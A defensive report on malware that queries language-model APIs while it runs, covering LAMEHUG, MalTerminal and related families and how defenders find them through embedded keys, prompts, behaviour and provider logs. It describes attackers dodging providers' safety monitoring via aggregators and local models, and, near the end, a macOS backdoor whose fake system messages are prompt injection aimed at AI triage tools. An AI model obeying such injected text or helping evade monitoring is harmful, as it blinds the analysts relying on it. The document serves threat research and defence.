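# Detecting malware that queries language model APIs while it runs

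## How malware uses a language model, and who can see it

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on, by stealing files, spying, or locking the machine until somebody pays. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces more text, including code. Since 2025, security researchers have been finding malware that uses an LLM during an attack. It sends the model a written instruction, receives code or commands, and runs them on the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first programs of this kind that Google's analysts had found, including one that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, had used in live operations.

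LLM-enabled malware, in the strict sense, queries a model while it runs and acts on the reply. The looser term AI-enabled malware also covers programs written with a model's help, and even programs whose only link to AI is a brand name. For example, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, Unit 42, included cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Figures for AI-enabled malware are therefore a poor guide to how common LLM-enabled malware is. The strict sense also excludes AI agents that attackers use to scan targets for weaknesses and write exploits. These agents are a main theme of Google's November 2026 threat report, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

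Most known LLM-enabled malware depends on a model that runs on the servers of an outside provider, such as Google, OpenAI or Hugging Face. The provider can keep a record of what the malware sends and can refuse later requests.

### One request to a hosted model

Programs reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies. Businesses use the same APIs for customer-service bots and translation tools, and malicious requests have the same parts as legitimate ones.

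The malware first opens an encrypted connection to the provider's endpoint, the internet address at which the provider's servers accept requests. (Security people also call a user's computer an endpoint, hence "endpoint detection" for software that watches what programs do there. The two senses have nothing to do with each other.)

The request includes an API key, a long secret string that the provider uses to identify the account and bill it. Some malware has the key embedded in its own file, where anyone who has the file can find it. The account may not be the attacker's; Google's analysts think that LAMEHUG, the APT28 tool, probably used stolen keys.

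The request also specifies a model, since one provider may offer many. LAMEHUG specifies a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that queries Google's Gemini, requests the latest version of a certain Gemini model so that it can keep working after Google retires an older release.

The malware also needs a prompt, an instruction to the model in ordinary language. LAMEHUG uses a hard-coded prompt, one written in advance and fixed in the program. It requests Windows commands that gather information about the computer and copy documents into one folder. It also requests the commands alone, with no formatting, because a simple program can't pick a command out of the surrounding explanation as a person can. PROMPTSPY, an Android program, goes further and requires a structured reply that gives a type of gesture and a position on the screen.

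The model's reply is text, which does no harm until the malware acts on it. LAMEHUG passes the commands to Windows without checking them, so Windows would try to run even a bad answer. HONESTCUE, another program that queries Gemini, receives source code, which it compiles and runs in the computer's memory. PROMPTSPY turns the reply into simulated taps and swipes, then sends the model a new description of the screen and repeats the process.

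### What this changes for signatures

An ordinary malicious program follows instructions that its author wrote into the file or that an operator sends from a command-and-control (C2) server, a machine under the attacker's control. The new families can receive commands from AI models instead of C2 servers, as Joyce (2025), a vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, noted in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. But LAMEHUG still sends the documents it collects to a server that the attackers control, and PROMPTSPY keeps a C2 channel, so the old methods of finding and blocking such servers are still of some use.

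The bigger change is to signatures, the descriptions of known malware that antivirus programs match against the contents of files. The simplest signature is a hash, a short value computed from the whole file. A YARA rule is more flexible because it searches files for a pattern of text or bytes.

How much generated code weakens hashes and signatures depends on the malware's design. A program that only fetches commands doesn't change its own file, so a hash of that file still matches every exact copy. But defenders can't write a signature for the harmful commands, since they are not in the file and the model may word them differently on the next run. Dongaonkar, who analysed the ransomware PromptLock for the security company SonicWall, found hard-coded prompts where conventional ransomware would have ready-made routines. PROMPTFLUX poses a harder problem because one version uses Gemini to rewrite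 the program's whole source code every hour. If that worked as intended, each new copy would have a new hash. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that HONESTCUE leaves no file on the disk for the code it compiles from the model's reply. A scanner that checks stored files therefore has nothing to check at that stage.

Behavioural detection watches for suspicious actions rather than trying to recognise the file. For example, a newly installed program might collect documents from several folders and upload them. Unit 42 argues that this is enough, because AI changes how the code is written but not how it runs. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells behavioural detection. Its samples also came from the broader class of AI-enabled malware, so applying the claim to LLM-enabled malware relies more on argument than on measurement. The argument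 is still reasonable, because a command that copies every document on the desktop does the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Four places to see it from

An analyst with a copy of the malware can examine the file without running it and may find the API key, the prompts, the model's name and the provider's address. The prompts often reveal what the program is for. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*, which summarizes a conference talk by two of the security company's researchers, describes searching for malware by its embedded prompts and keys, because signatures fail against code that a model generates at runtime. The file doesn't contain the model's replies, however, or show whether anyone used the program against a real target. Attackers can also hide the strings. Google's analysts saw newer LAMEHUG samples with added obfuscation, meaning changes that make a program harder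 to read. Attackers could also keep the key out of the file altogether. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* suggests that malware authors may move the model to the C2 side, so that the attacker's server sends the prompts and the malware receives finished commands. From the victim's side, this would look like ordinary C2 traffic.

Endpoint detection software, if installed on the infected computer, can record which processes the malware started, which files it touched, and where it connected. It can also capture the generated commands as they run, which analysis of the malware file cannot do. It will usually miss the prompt, because the malware encrypts its request before sending it, so it may record a strange burst of commands without any sign that a model wrote them. Monitoring is even harder when a legitimate program contacts the model. For example, QUIETVAULT, which steals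 developers' credentials, uses AI tools that the victim has already installed.

A company's network monitoring can usually see the destination, time and amount of data, but encryption hides the key, the prompt and the reply. Some companies decrypt their employees' traffic at a gateway and would see more. A connection to Google or Hugging Face is weak evidence of malware in an office where half the staff use AI tools, but it is worth investigating if it comes from a database server that has no reason to use a language model. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Begin Using LLM Models to Develop “Intelligent Malware”*, a notice that summarises press reporting, passes on experts' advice to watch outbound traffic to AI services closely and to tighten controls on what may leave the network. The advice is sound, but it works only for defenders who know which of their machines should be connecting to these services.

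The provider has a view of this malware that nobody had of older malware. Its servers must decrypt each request to answer it, so its logs can hold the account, the prompt, the reply and the address the request came from. The provider can't see what the program does with the reply. Many legitimate installers contain code that downloads and runs a file, and Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that HONESTCUE's prompts would be unlikely to look malicious without the context of the malware.

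A provider also can't see requests sent to other companies' models. Google, for example, can read requests to Gemini but has no access to Hugging Face's logs. Attackers can also send requests through aggregators, services that pool many accounts behind one address. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that aggregators can mask individual traffic patterns from a provider's safety monitoring. An attacker with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not need a provider. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, a Romanian account of Google's September 2026 report, describes a spying group, UNC6508, that avoided commercial providers' filters and monitoring by installing a model on computers it had broken into.

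Most defenders have one of these four views, perhaps two, but combining them reveals more. A key embedded in the malware links two of them. An analyst who finds the key in a file can pass it to the provider, which can look up the account and read whatever else that key has sent, including requests from previously unknown victims. A provider may also notice odd prompts first, and somebody can then search malware collections for the same wording. Google is unusually well placed to do this because it runs Gemini and owns VirusTotal, the largest public repository of suspicious files.

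### What it costs the attacker to change

The Pyramid of Pain is the usual measure of how much a detection hinders an attacker. It ranks indicators (the traces by which defenders recognise an attack) by how hard they are for the attacker to replace. The security analyst David Bianco proposed it in a blog post in March 2013 and applied it to the stages of an attack six days later, in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013).

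File hashes are at the bottom, because changing a single bit of a file gives it a new one. IP addresses are next, then domain names, which an attacker has to register and which may take a day or two to become visible across the internet. Artifacts, the distinctive marks a tool leaves on a network or computer, are in the middle. An attacker who loses one has to reconfigure or recompile the tool. The tools themselves are higher up, and tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's whole way of working, are at the top.

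Bianco's pyramid has no level for API keys, so placing them takes some judgement. An embedded key fits the middle. If the provider revokes it, every copy of the malware that relies on it loses its model at once, and the attacker has to build and distribute a new version. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* makes the same point when it calls such malware fragile. Revocation also reaches further than blocking an IP address, which protects only the networks that apply the block. But the placement depends on the malware's design. PROMPTSPY can receive a new key over its C2 channel, so losing a key is closer to losing an IP address, and its operators can recover in minutes if they have a spare. The Google Threat Intelligence Group report of May 2026 also found attackers using scripts to register accounts automatically, which makes spare keys easy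 to get.

A YARA rule that matches the general format of a provider's keys is harder to evade than one that matches a single key, because it still works after the attacker switches to another key from the same provider. Bianco put YARA signatures that survive moderate changes at the level of tools, and this rule arguably belongs there.

A search for a prompt's exact wording is also easy to defeat, since an attacker can reword a sentence faster than they can rewrite a routine, though the new prompt must still produce a reply that the program can use. A search for meaning is harder to evade, because rewording a request to steal documents doesn't change its purpose. SentinelOne's researchers paired their prompt search with small language-model classifiers that judged whether a prompt was malicious.

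Behaviour is at the top of the pyramid. An attacker who wants the victim's files has to collect them and get them out, whichever model writes the commands. The problem with detecting behaviour is false alarms. In *Summiting the Pyramid*, part of a project at the security organisation MITRE that builds on Bianco's idea, Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) call for detection that is accurate as well as robust. Accuracy is difficult here because the coding assistants that many programmers use also query a model and run the code it returns.

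### The cases

The table lists malware that researchers have found querying a language model. The information on use in real attacks comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, except in two rows. The MalTerminal row follows The Hacker News (2025), which reported no evidence of use in the wild. The last row comes from TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, which summarises a later Google report. "By" before a date means that the earliest of these reports to mention the program appeared then, though researchers may have discovered it earlier.

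| Name | Found or reported | Model called | Seen in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (Google's name: PROMPTSTEAL) | Found June 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face | Yes, by APT28 |
| PROMPTFLUX | Found June 2025, reported November 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, latest version | No; experimental |
| MalTerminal | Reported September 2025 | GPT-4 | No evidence of it |
| PromptLock | By September 2025 | gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model | No; proof of concept |
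| HONESTCUE | Found September 2025, reported February 2026 | Gemini | None reported; probably proof of concept |
| QUIETVAULT | By November 2025 | Whichever AI tool the victim has installed | Yes |
| PROMPTSPY | By May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unclear; Google named no victims |
| Unnamed backdoor in a cloud container | Reported November 2026 | Not named | Yes |

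## LAMEHUG: the APT28 tool that asked a model on Hugging Face for its commands

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to executive government bodies. The senders posed as a ministry representative and used an email account they had broken into. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary from SSSCIP, the state communications service to which CERT-UA belongs, describes the attachment as a ZIP archive with a Ukrainian name meaning "Attachment.pdf.zip". The archive contained a similarly named file ending in .pif, an old Windows file type that runs as a program when opened. CERT-UA called the program LAMEHUG and published its alert, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), on 17 July.

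The case reached CERT-UA as a phishing report, and the malware's use of a language model seems to have played no part in its discovery. Google's analysts had come across the same tool in June and track it as PROMPTSTEAL. Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed in November that PROMPTSTEAL is the malware CERT-UA reports as LAMEHUG. Anyone searching for published indicators needs both names.

### From the attachment to the stolen documents

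The attackers disguised the program in more than one way. The Hacker News (2025) lists three versions: the .pif file, a program named to look like an "uncensored" AI image generator, and a Python script called image.py. It reports that all three were in the emailed archive, but SSSCIP mentions only the .pif file, so it isn't certain which versions the officials received.

Researchers at Splunk, a security and monitoring company owned by Cisco, analyzed several samples. One contains a working image generator that takes a description from the victim and requests a picture through Hugging Face. Meanwhile, a second thread, which runs alongside the first, sends LAMEHUG's own requests to the language model. Another sample opens a decoy PDF, with text aimed at a government agency, while the same hidden function runs in the background. The image generator is the cleverer disguise because it gives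 the program an innocent reason to contact Hugging Face.

The hidden function sends the two fixed prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model made by Alibaba. It uses the first to get commands that list the computer's hardware, running processes, services, network connections, and Windows domain (the directory through which an organisation manages its accounts and machines). It uses the second to get commands that copy the Office, PDF and text files in the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders.

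Splunk's researchers intercepted the model's replies to see what LAMEHUG would run. The inventory commands used standard Windows utilities such as systeminfo, which describes the machine, and whoami, which gives the current user's name. For the documents, the model's command used xcopy, a file-copying tool. LAMEHUG ran these commands and gathered the results in one folder, C:\ProgramData\info.

The program then uploaded the folder's contents to a server the attackers controlled. One variant used SSH, an encrypted protocol for logging in to remote machines, and carried the server's address, username and password in its code. Another used an HTTP POST request, which browsers use to submit forms. According to SSSCIP, the servers were legitimate machines that the attackers had compromised. A defender who blocks only addresses with a bad reputation may therefore let the upload through.

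An ordinary script could have run the same few commands without a language model or Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *APT28’s Toolkit* quotes Süleyman Özarslan, co-founder of the security company Picus, who read the source code and called it "arguably the most inefficient malware design I've seen in years". The prompts that Google published are fixed and contain no information about the victim's computer, so they don't support the description by Splunk's researchers of malware that adapts its behaviour in real time. The commands may differ from one run to the next, but only because the model may word its answer differently.

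Querying a model gave the attackers one advantage, which was to keep the harmful commands out of the file that antivirus programs scan. They may also have been experimenting. Vitaly Simonovich of the network security company Cato Networks told VentureBeat that APT28 was using the technique to probe Ukrainian cyber defences. This is one researcher's interpretation, but it would explain why a capable group sent out such a clumsy tool.

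### How sure the attribution is

CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence, which in intelligence work usually means the evidence is credible but leaves room for another explanation. (CERT-UA calls the group UAC-0001, and some companies call it Fancy Bear or Forest Blizzard.) The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that the alert didn't explain this judgement.

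Google Threat Intelligence Group said without qualification that it had identified APT28 using the malware against Ukraine. This carries some weight because Google's analysts saw the tool a month before the emails reached CERT-UA and may have had their own evidence. But they didn't publish any evidence either, so an outsider can't tell whether the firmer wording reflects better information or a different house style. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in its public catalogue of attackers' tools and techniques, also names APT28 without qualification, but it cites earlier published reports, so it shouldn't count as a third independent finding.

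Google's analysts also said this was the first time they had seen malware query a language model in live operations. MITRE makes the broader claim that LAMEHUG is the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack workflow, and Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, noted that others were documenting it in similar terms. SentinelOne's researchers have since found MalTerminal, which may be older, but nobody has reported it in a real attack, so it doesn't affect Google's narrower claim.

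"Live operations" here means that the attackers sent the tool to real targets. SSSCIP and Google both describe what LAMEHUG is built to steal, but neither says whether it stole any documents from a ministry.

### What gave it away

LAMEHUG left traces at every stage, though no single defender could see them all.

| Trace | Who could see it | Why a defender might miss or dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
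| API tokens in the file | An analyst with a copy; Hugging Face, when a token arrives with a request | The accounts probably belong to uninvolved people |
| Two fixed prompts | An analyst with a copy; Hugging Face | At least one variant encodes them |
| Connection to Hugging Face | Network monitoring; endpoint detection | Developers' machines make the same connection, and one disguise is an AI program |
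| Burst of inventory commands | Endpoint detection | Administrators run the same commands |
| Documents collecting in one folder | Endpoint detection | A new version could use a different folder |
| Upload to the attackers' server | Network monitoring | The server belongs to a legitimate organisation |

On a computer that LAMEHUG has already infected, the most important signs are the burst of inventory commands and the documents collecting in one folder. Both still appear when the model's wording changes. The model can list the inventory commands in a different order or choose another utility for part of the job, but the prompt still requires a description of the hardware, processes, services and network, and Windows has a limited number of tools that provide one. A program that runs many of these tools within seconds, just after somebody opened an email attachment, looks suspicious whatever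 order they run in.

The folder is even more constant. The prompts specify it because the upload code couldn't find the results if the model chose a new folder each time. The attackers could pick another folder for their next version, but all copies of that version would use it. Similarly, whatever command the model writes to copy documents, files from three personal folders end up together in a place where users don't normally keep them.

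### The published detections

Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a package of searches that customers can run on their own logs, contains 14 detections for LAMEHUG. Twelve look for inventory commands. Several of these cover wmic, a Windows tool that can report on the processor, disks, memory and network cards, and three cover dsquery, which looks up users, groups and computers in a Windows domain. Another detection looks for copy utilities being used on documents with common file extensions. The last looks for unusual programs using DNS to look up Hugging Face's internet address.

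Splunk classifies eleven of the fourteen detections as "anomaly" and two as "hunting", which roughly means that a match is a lead to combine with other evidence. This seems right, because Splunk's researchers acknowledge that administrators often use the disk command to inventory their machines, and a company that treated every whoami as an attack would get so many false alarms that its analysts would soon ignore them. The detections work best together. A machine that triggers six of them in a minute deserves attention even if none of the six would on its own.

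Splunk's researchers reconstructed the commands from replies they had intercepted, and the inventory searches look for the utilities in those commands by name. On another run, the model might return commands that use other utilities, which the searches would miss. Because there are a dozen searches, an attack would have to avoid many of these utilities to go undetected, but a defender shouldn't expect every search to match.

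The Hugging Face search has a more practical gap, because as published it counts lookups only from a short list of programs, including Python and PowerShell. The attackers packaged LAMEHUG with PyInstaller, which turns a Python script into a standalone program that runs under its own file name. The search should therefore catch the plain script, image.py, more reliably than the .pif file that CERT-UA found in the emails. Defenders can widen the search to cover any program that has no known reason to use Hugging Face, but they first have to work out which programs do.

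Splunk's detections also depend on logs that many organisations don't have. The inventory searches need a log of every program that starts, with its full command line, and the Hugging Face search needs a log of which program made each DNS query. Windows doesn't record all of this by default.

MITRE's ATT&CK entry for LAMEHUG, number S9035, breaks the malware down into standard numbered techniques so that a security team can check whether it can detect each one. It contains no searches. Of the 25 techniques and sub-techniques listed, only two concern the language model. MITRE files the queries to Hugging Face under two-way communication through a web service, which also covers malware that receives commands through any other legitimate website, and the encoding of the prompts under data encoding. The other 23 could describe any malware that arrives by email and steals documents. They include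 a misleading file name, a decoy, automated collection and a staging folder.

SOC Prime, which sells detection rules, also published rules tagged to CERT-UA's alert. They are written in Sigma, a common format that security teams can convert for their own monitoring products. The company's software can also turn the alert's indicators, such as hashes and addresses, into searches. These searches are quick to deploy, but they rely on the lowest levels of the Pyramid of Pain.

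### The tokens, and what Hugging Face could do

LAMEHUG had about 270 Hugging Face tokens (API keys), according to a Cato Networks figure reported by The Hacker News. Google's analysts think the tokens were probably stolen, and VentureBeat reported the theft as fact. Neither said who had owned them or how the attackers got them.

Public code is one possible source of the tokens. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* describes how researchers at Lasso Security searched code repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens that developers had left in their files. Hugging Face responded that it was working with GitHub and other platforms to keep valid tokens out of public repositories. An attacker could have collected working tokens this way without breaking into anything, but nothing published connects the tokens in Lasso's study to LAMEHUG.

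With 270 tokens, the program can presumably switch to another when one fails, so revoking a few would achieve very little. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* describes multiple keys in malware as a redundancy tactic.

However, the attackers had to include the spare tokens in the program. SentinelOne lists LAMEHUG among the malware families that hard-code their keys and prompts, so an analyst with the file could have sent all the tokens to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could then have cancelled them at once and warned the owners, who may still not know that a Russian spying group was using their accounts.

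Hugging Face could also have noticed the malware on its own, but only by comparing prompts across accounts. A single developer's account suddenly requesting a list of inventory commands would not stand out, because administrators use coding models for this. Hundreds of unrelated accounts sending the same two requests, word for word, would be very hard to explain innocently. The request records might also have pointed to infected computers that nobody had reported to CERT-UA.

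It is unclear whether Hugging Face did any of this. SSSCIP, Google, Splunk and MITRE describe the use of its service, but none of them mentions any action by the company. It may well have cancelled the tokens quietly. Splunk's experiment provides weak evidence, because its researchers obtained replies from the model. If they ran the malware unaltered, at least one token still worked after CERT-UA's alert, but they may equally have substituted their own token.

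Revoking the API tokens might only have delayed the attackers. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct is an open-weight model, so a group with APT28's resources could run it on its own hardware without any tokens.

### Later samples

Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA had already found two variants of LAMEHUG that steal data in different ways. These may be the SSH and HTTP variants that Splunk's researchers analyzed. It isn't clear which variant came first.

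The HTTP variant also stores its prompts in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. Base64 is not encryption, and an analyst can decode it in seconds, but a search for the prompts' plain wording would miss the file. It is unclear from Splunk's description whether the program decodes the prompts before sending them. If it does, Hugging Face would still receive them as ordinary text.

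By November 2025, Google's analysts had seen new samples with added obfuscation and a different C2 method, and concluded that development was continuing. These changes make the file harder to read and the server harder to find, but the analysts did not report any change to the model, the information LAMEHUG collects, or how it runs the replies. MITRE's April 2026 entry still lists C:\ProgramData\info as the staging folder, but it relies on earlier reports, so the attackers may have changed the folder since.

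## MalTerminal: finding malware by searching files for API keys and prompts

CERT-UA learned of LAMEHUG because somebody reported suspicious emails. Alex Delamotte, Vitaly Kamluk and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, set out to find LLM-enabled malware that nobody had reported. They searched for API keys and prompts, which such programs usually need in order to use a model. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro presented the results in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* at LABScon, SentinelLABS' own conference, in September 2025.

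The search found a program the researchers named MalTerminal, which may be the oldest known LLM-enabled malware. It also returned thousands of harmless files, and much of the work was filtering them out.

### The shape of a key

Providers usually give their API keys a fixed format. OpenAI's keys contain the name "OpenAI" encoded in Base64, which appears as the same eight-character string in every key. Anthropic's keys have a fixed prefix. A YARA rule can search for these constant parts without containing any particular key.

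Accidental matches are very rare. Base64 has 64 symbols, so a random eight-character string would match OpenAI's identifier with a probability of 1 in 64⁸, or about 1 in 281 trillion. Even a file of 16 million random characters would have less than one chance in ten million of containing it. A match therefore almost always means that the file contains a key, or a dummy key written as an example, but it doesn't show what the key is for.

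*LLM Malware In the Wild* (Delamotte, 2025), the advance description of the talk, describes the researchers' rule as covering both OpenAI and Anthropic. They used it for a retrohunt, a search of files already in a repository, which can find malware that everyone missed when it first arrived. They searched a year of VirusTotal files and found more than 7,000 that matched, containing more than 6,000 different keys.

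Most of these files were not malware. Typically, a developer writes a small program that uses GPT-4, pastes the API key into the code and shares the program. Somebody then uploads it to VirusTotal to check that it is safe. Leaving the key in the code is a security mistake, because anyone who can download the file can use the model at the developer's expense.

There were almost as many keys as files, which fits this explanation, because thousands of unrelated developers would mostly use different keys. If a few malware families had produced most of the matches, many files would probably have shared the same keys. The ratio is only a rough guide, since a few files with hundreds of keys each could distort it.

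Delamotte's description of the talk emphasized the dangerous files more. The talk was to cover several malware families with real keys that used commercial models to write phishing emails, sort victims, get around code signing (the check that a program comes from a known publisher) and generate harmful code on the victim's computer. Both accounts can be true if these files were a small share of the matches. Security Affairs reports only that some of the matches had links to real malware, without saying how many.

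### From 7,000 files to a few suspects

One way to narrow the pile was to look for files with several keys. A legitimate program usually needs only one, because its developer has one account with the provider, while malware may include spares. LAMEHUG is the extreme case: Wüest (2025), in a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, put its number of keys at 283, slightly above the figure from Cato Networks. (Those were Hugging Face tokens, so a rule for OpenAI and Anthropic keys would not have matched them.)

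Harmless files can also contain several API keys. A program that offers a choice between GPT and Claude needs a key for each, and an archive of old projects could contain dozens. Searching only for files with several keys also misses any malware that has just one, so the number of keys is better for deciding which files to open first than for deciding which to discard.

The researchers also searched programs for text that looks like a prompt. A prompt often gives the model a role and a format for its answer, unlike the error messages, file paths and labels that make up most of the text in a program.

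Customer-service bots also contain prompts, so the researchers used small language models to score the text they found for malicious intent. A list of forbidden words would have flagged a training program that explains ransomware, and missed a prompt that asks for code to encrypt every document but never uses the word "ransomware".

The prompt search also works on files that contain no API key. The PromptLock malware, for example, has no provider's key because it uses an open-weight model.

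It isn't clear how much each method contributed to finding MalTerminal. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro credit the prompt search and the classifiers, while Cyber Security News says the researchers focused on files with several API keys and also searched for malicious prompts. The researchers may have used the keys to choose which files to examine and the prompts to decide which were malicious.

### What a second filter is worth

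A hypothetical example shows why the researchers couldn't stop at the key search. If 20 of the 7,000 matching files were malicious, only one match in 350 would be malware. An analyst who spent half an hour on each file would need 3,500 hours, nearly two working years, to check them all.

The value of a second filter depends on two rates. One is the share of malicious files that it keeps, called its sensitivity (s below). The other is the share of harmless files that it wrongly keeps, called its false-positive rate (f). If p is the share of malicious files before filtering, then the share afterwards is:

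p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

For example, a filter that kept 90% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones would leave 18 malicious files and about 70 harmless ones. Roughly one alert in five would be real, and the analyst could check them all in 44 hours.

| Second filter (hypothetical) | Malicious files left | Harmless files left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6,980 | 0.3% |
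| Keeps 90% of malicious, 10% of harmless | 18 | 698 | 2.5% |
| Keeps 90% of malicious, 1% of harmless | 18 | 70 | 20% |
| Keeps 90% of malicious, 0.1% of harmless | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Keeps 50% of malicious, 0.1% of harmless | 10 | 7 | 59% |

The usefulness of the analyst's list depends mostly on the false-positive rate. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of malicious files and 90% of harmless ones would still leave the analyst with 39 harmless files for every malicious one. A classifier that misses half the malware but almost never flags a harmless file produces a much better list, although ten malicious files would go undetected without anyone knowing.

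Adding a third filter helps less than these figures suggest if it makes the same mistakes as the second. For example, a program from a legitimate company that sells simulated attacks to test its customers' defences may well contain several keys and a prompt that requests harmful code. It would then pass both the key filter and the prompt filter. The prompt's wording is malicious, and a classifier that reads only the text cannot determine who wrote it or who had permission to use it.

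A company that searched its own file servers with the same key rule would probably get a larger share of harmless matches than SentinelLABS did. People upload files to VirusTotal partly because they are suspicious of them, whereas a company with many programmers will have plenty of keys in ordinary scripts. The search would still be useful for finding keys that staff should not have left in their code.

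The best second filter would be the API provider's logs, because a month of requests made with a key would often show whether it belonged to a translation app or a ransomware generator.

### A menu with two choices

MalTerminal is a Windows program compiled from Python. The user chooses either ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment, or a reverse shell, which connects the infected computer to the attacker's machine to receive commands. The program then uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate the code for that choice.

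SentinelLABS also found related Python scripts. Some, such as testAPI.py and TestMal2.py, do the same job as the Windows program and show the same menu. Others contain a defensive tool called FalconShield, which checks a Python file for certain patterns and uses GPT to classify the file as malicious or not. If the file is classified as malicious, FalconShield also uses GPT to write a malware analysis report.

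The Hacker News reported that MalTerminal might be a proof of concept or a tool for a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to test its defences. The files support this. The menu makes sense for somebody giving a demonstration or preparing an attack, but ransomware on a victim's computer would be unlikely to offer the victim a choice. The word "test" in several file names also suggests an experiment, as does the scanner for malicious code that came with the attack tool. A criminal could still have written MalTerminal, but nobody has found evidence of an attack with it.

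The claim that MalTerminal is the earliest known example is based on the OpenAI endpoint (the internet address) to which it sends requests. According to the researchers, OpenAI deprecated that endpoint in early November 2023, meaning it told developers to stop using it. The researchers inferred that MalTerminal was written before then. The program uses GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so it probably dates from the eight months in between.

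This is good evidence but not proof. Programmers often copy old examples, and a deprecated service may keep working for a while, so somebody could have written MalTerminal in 2024 from an outdated tutorial. The researchers were right to call it only "likely" the earliest finding. Cisco's security research group, Talos, starts its timeline with LAMEHUG in July 2025, and Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) calls LAMEHUG the earliest known sample, but MalTerminal is probably more than a year and a half older.

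If the date is right, the program existed for almost two years before SentinelLABS described it. It may also have stopped working at some point, because its old, hard-coded endpoint would work only while the provider supported it.

### The other things the search found

The prompt search also found a wide range of other tools that use language models for offensive work. Security Affairs quotes the SentinelLABS report on prompts for agents that break into networks, generators of shellcode (small pieces of machine code that an attacker runs after exploiting a flaw) and "a multitude of WormGPT copycats". WormGPT is a chatbot that criminals sold as a model without safety restrictions.

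Some of the tools on its list could be used for legitimate security work. They include an assistant for testers who use Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and an agent for red-team benchmarking. One tool used a model to find vulnerabilities in code, and another used a model to insert them. Teachers and researchers also insert vulnerabilities to make exercises and test scanners, so even that tool isn't necessarily malicious.

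Other finds had little to do with breaking into computers. One agent searched for information about people, which most commercial providers forbid. Another tool controlled a mobile phone by analysing its screen, and a third used a model to navigate websites, possibly to get past checks meant to block bots. PROMPTSPY later used a model to control an Android screen in much the same way as the phone tool, but there is no evidence of a connection between them.

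This variety shows that a prompt search finds text requesting something harmful or prohibited in any kind of program. An analyst still has to establish whether the program runs the model's reply on somebody else's computer, as LLM-enabled malware does, or just shows it to a user. Counting every hit as malware would considerably inflate the malware count.

### When the key or the prompt is out of sight

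If malware fetches its API key from a server after it starts, as PROMPTSPY can, the file contains no key. A search of stored files would then have to rely on the prompt, which the attacker can also move to the server. The attacker needs a working server for this, which gives network defenders something to look for.

Encryption hides an API key from a search even though the key is still in the file. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes VOLTA-AUTODOXER, a program that Talos analysed. It steals passwords, payment cards and much else, builds a profile of the victim, and sends the profile to a model, by default Anthropic's Claude, to assess which of the victim's possessions are worth the most. VOLTA-AUTODOXER is a borderline case of LLM-enabled malware because it sends the model's reply to the attacker instead of running it.

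The malware seems to be a product for resale. Its template has six slots for details such as the customer's API key and Telegram channel, which the seller fills in when building each copy. The program encrypts these credentials, so a YARA rule that searches millions of files for the plain text of a key would not find them. An analyst who already suspects a particular file can still recover them from it.

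VOLTA-AUTODOXER would evade a rule for Anthropic keys even without encryption. It reaches Claude through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, so it needs an OpenRouter key instead. A search for only the large model companies' keys will miss malware that goes through an intermediary.

Some key formats are also less useful than OpenAI's. Google has long used the same format for Gemini keys as for Maps and other services, so a match may have nothing to do with a language model. Another provider might issue keys made of random letters and digits with no constant part. A rule could then match only the length and type of characters, and would also return every hash and session code that looked similar.

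Attackers can also access models without their own API key. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists public APIs that require no key, leaked keys from developers' files, and privately run model servers left open to the internet. A leaked OpenAI key has the normal format, so a key search can still find it. Malware that uses an open server or a keyless API may contain nothing more distinctive than an internet address.

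The text that the prompt search finds may also be written to manipulate the model that examines it. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* reports on macOS.Gaslight, a program that SentinelLABS linked to North Korea. The program contained 38 fake system messages about errors and expired sessions, apparently meant to make an analyst's AI tool give up or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS advised developers of such tools to treat a sample's contents as hostile input and never as instructions. A classifier that can only return a score is safer than an agent that can abandon the job, though misleading text could still change the score.

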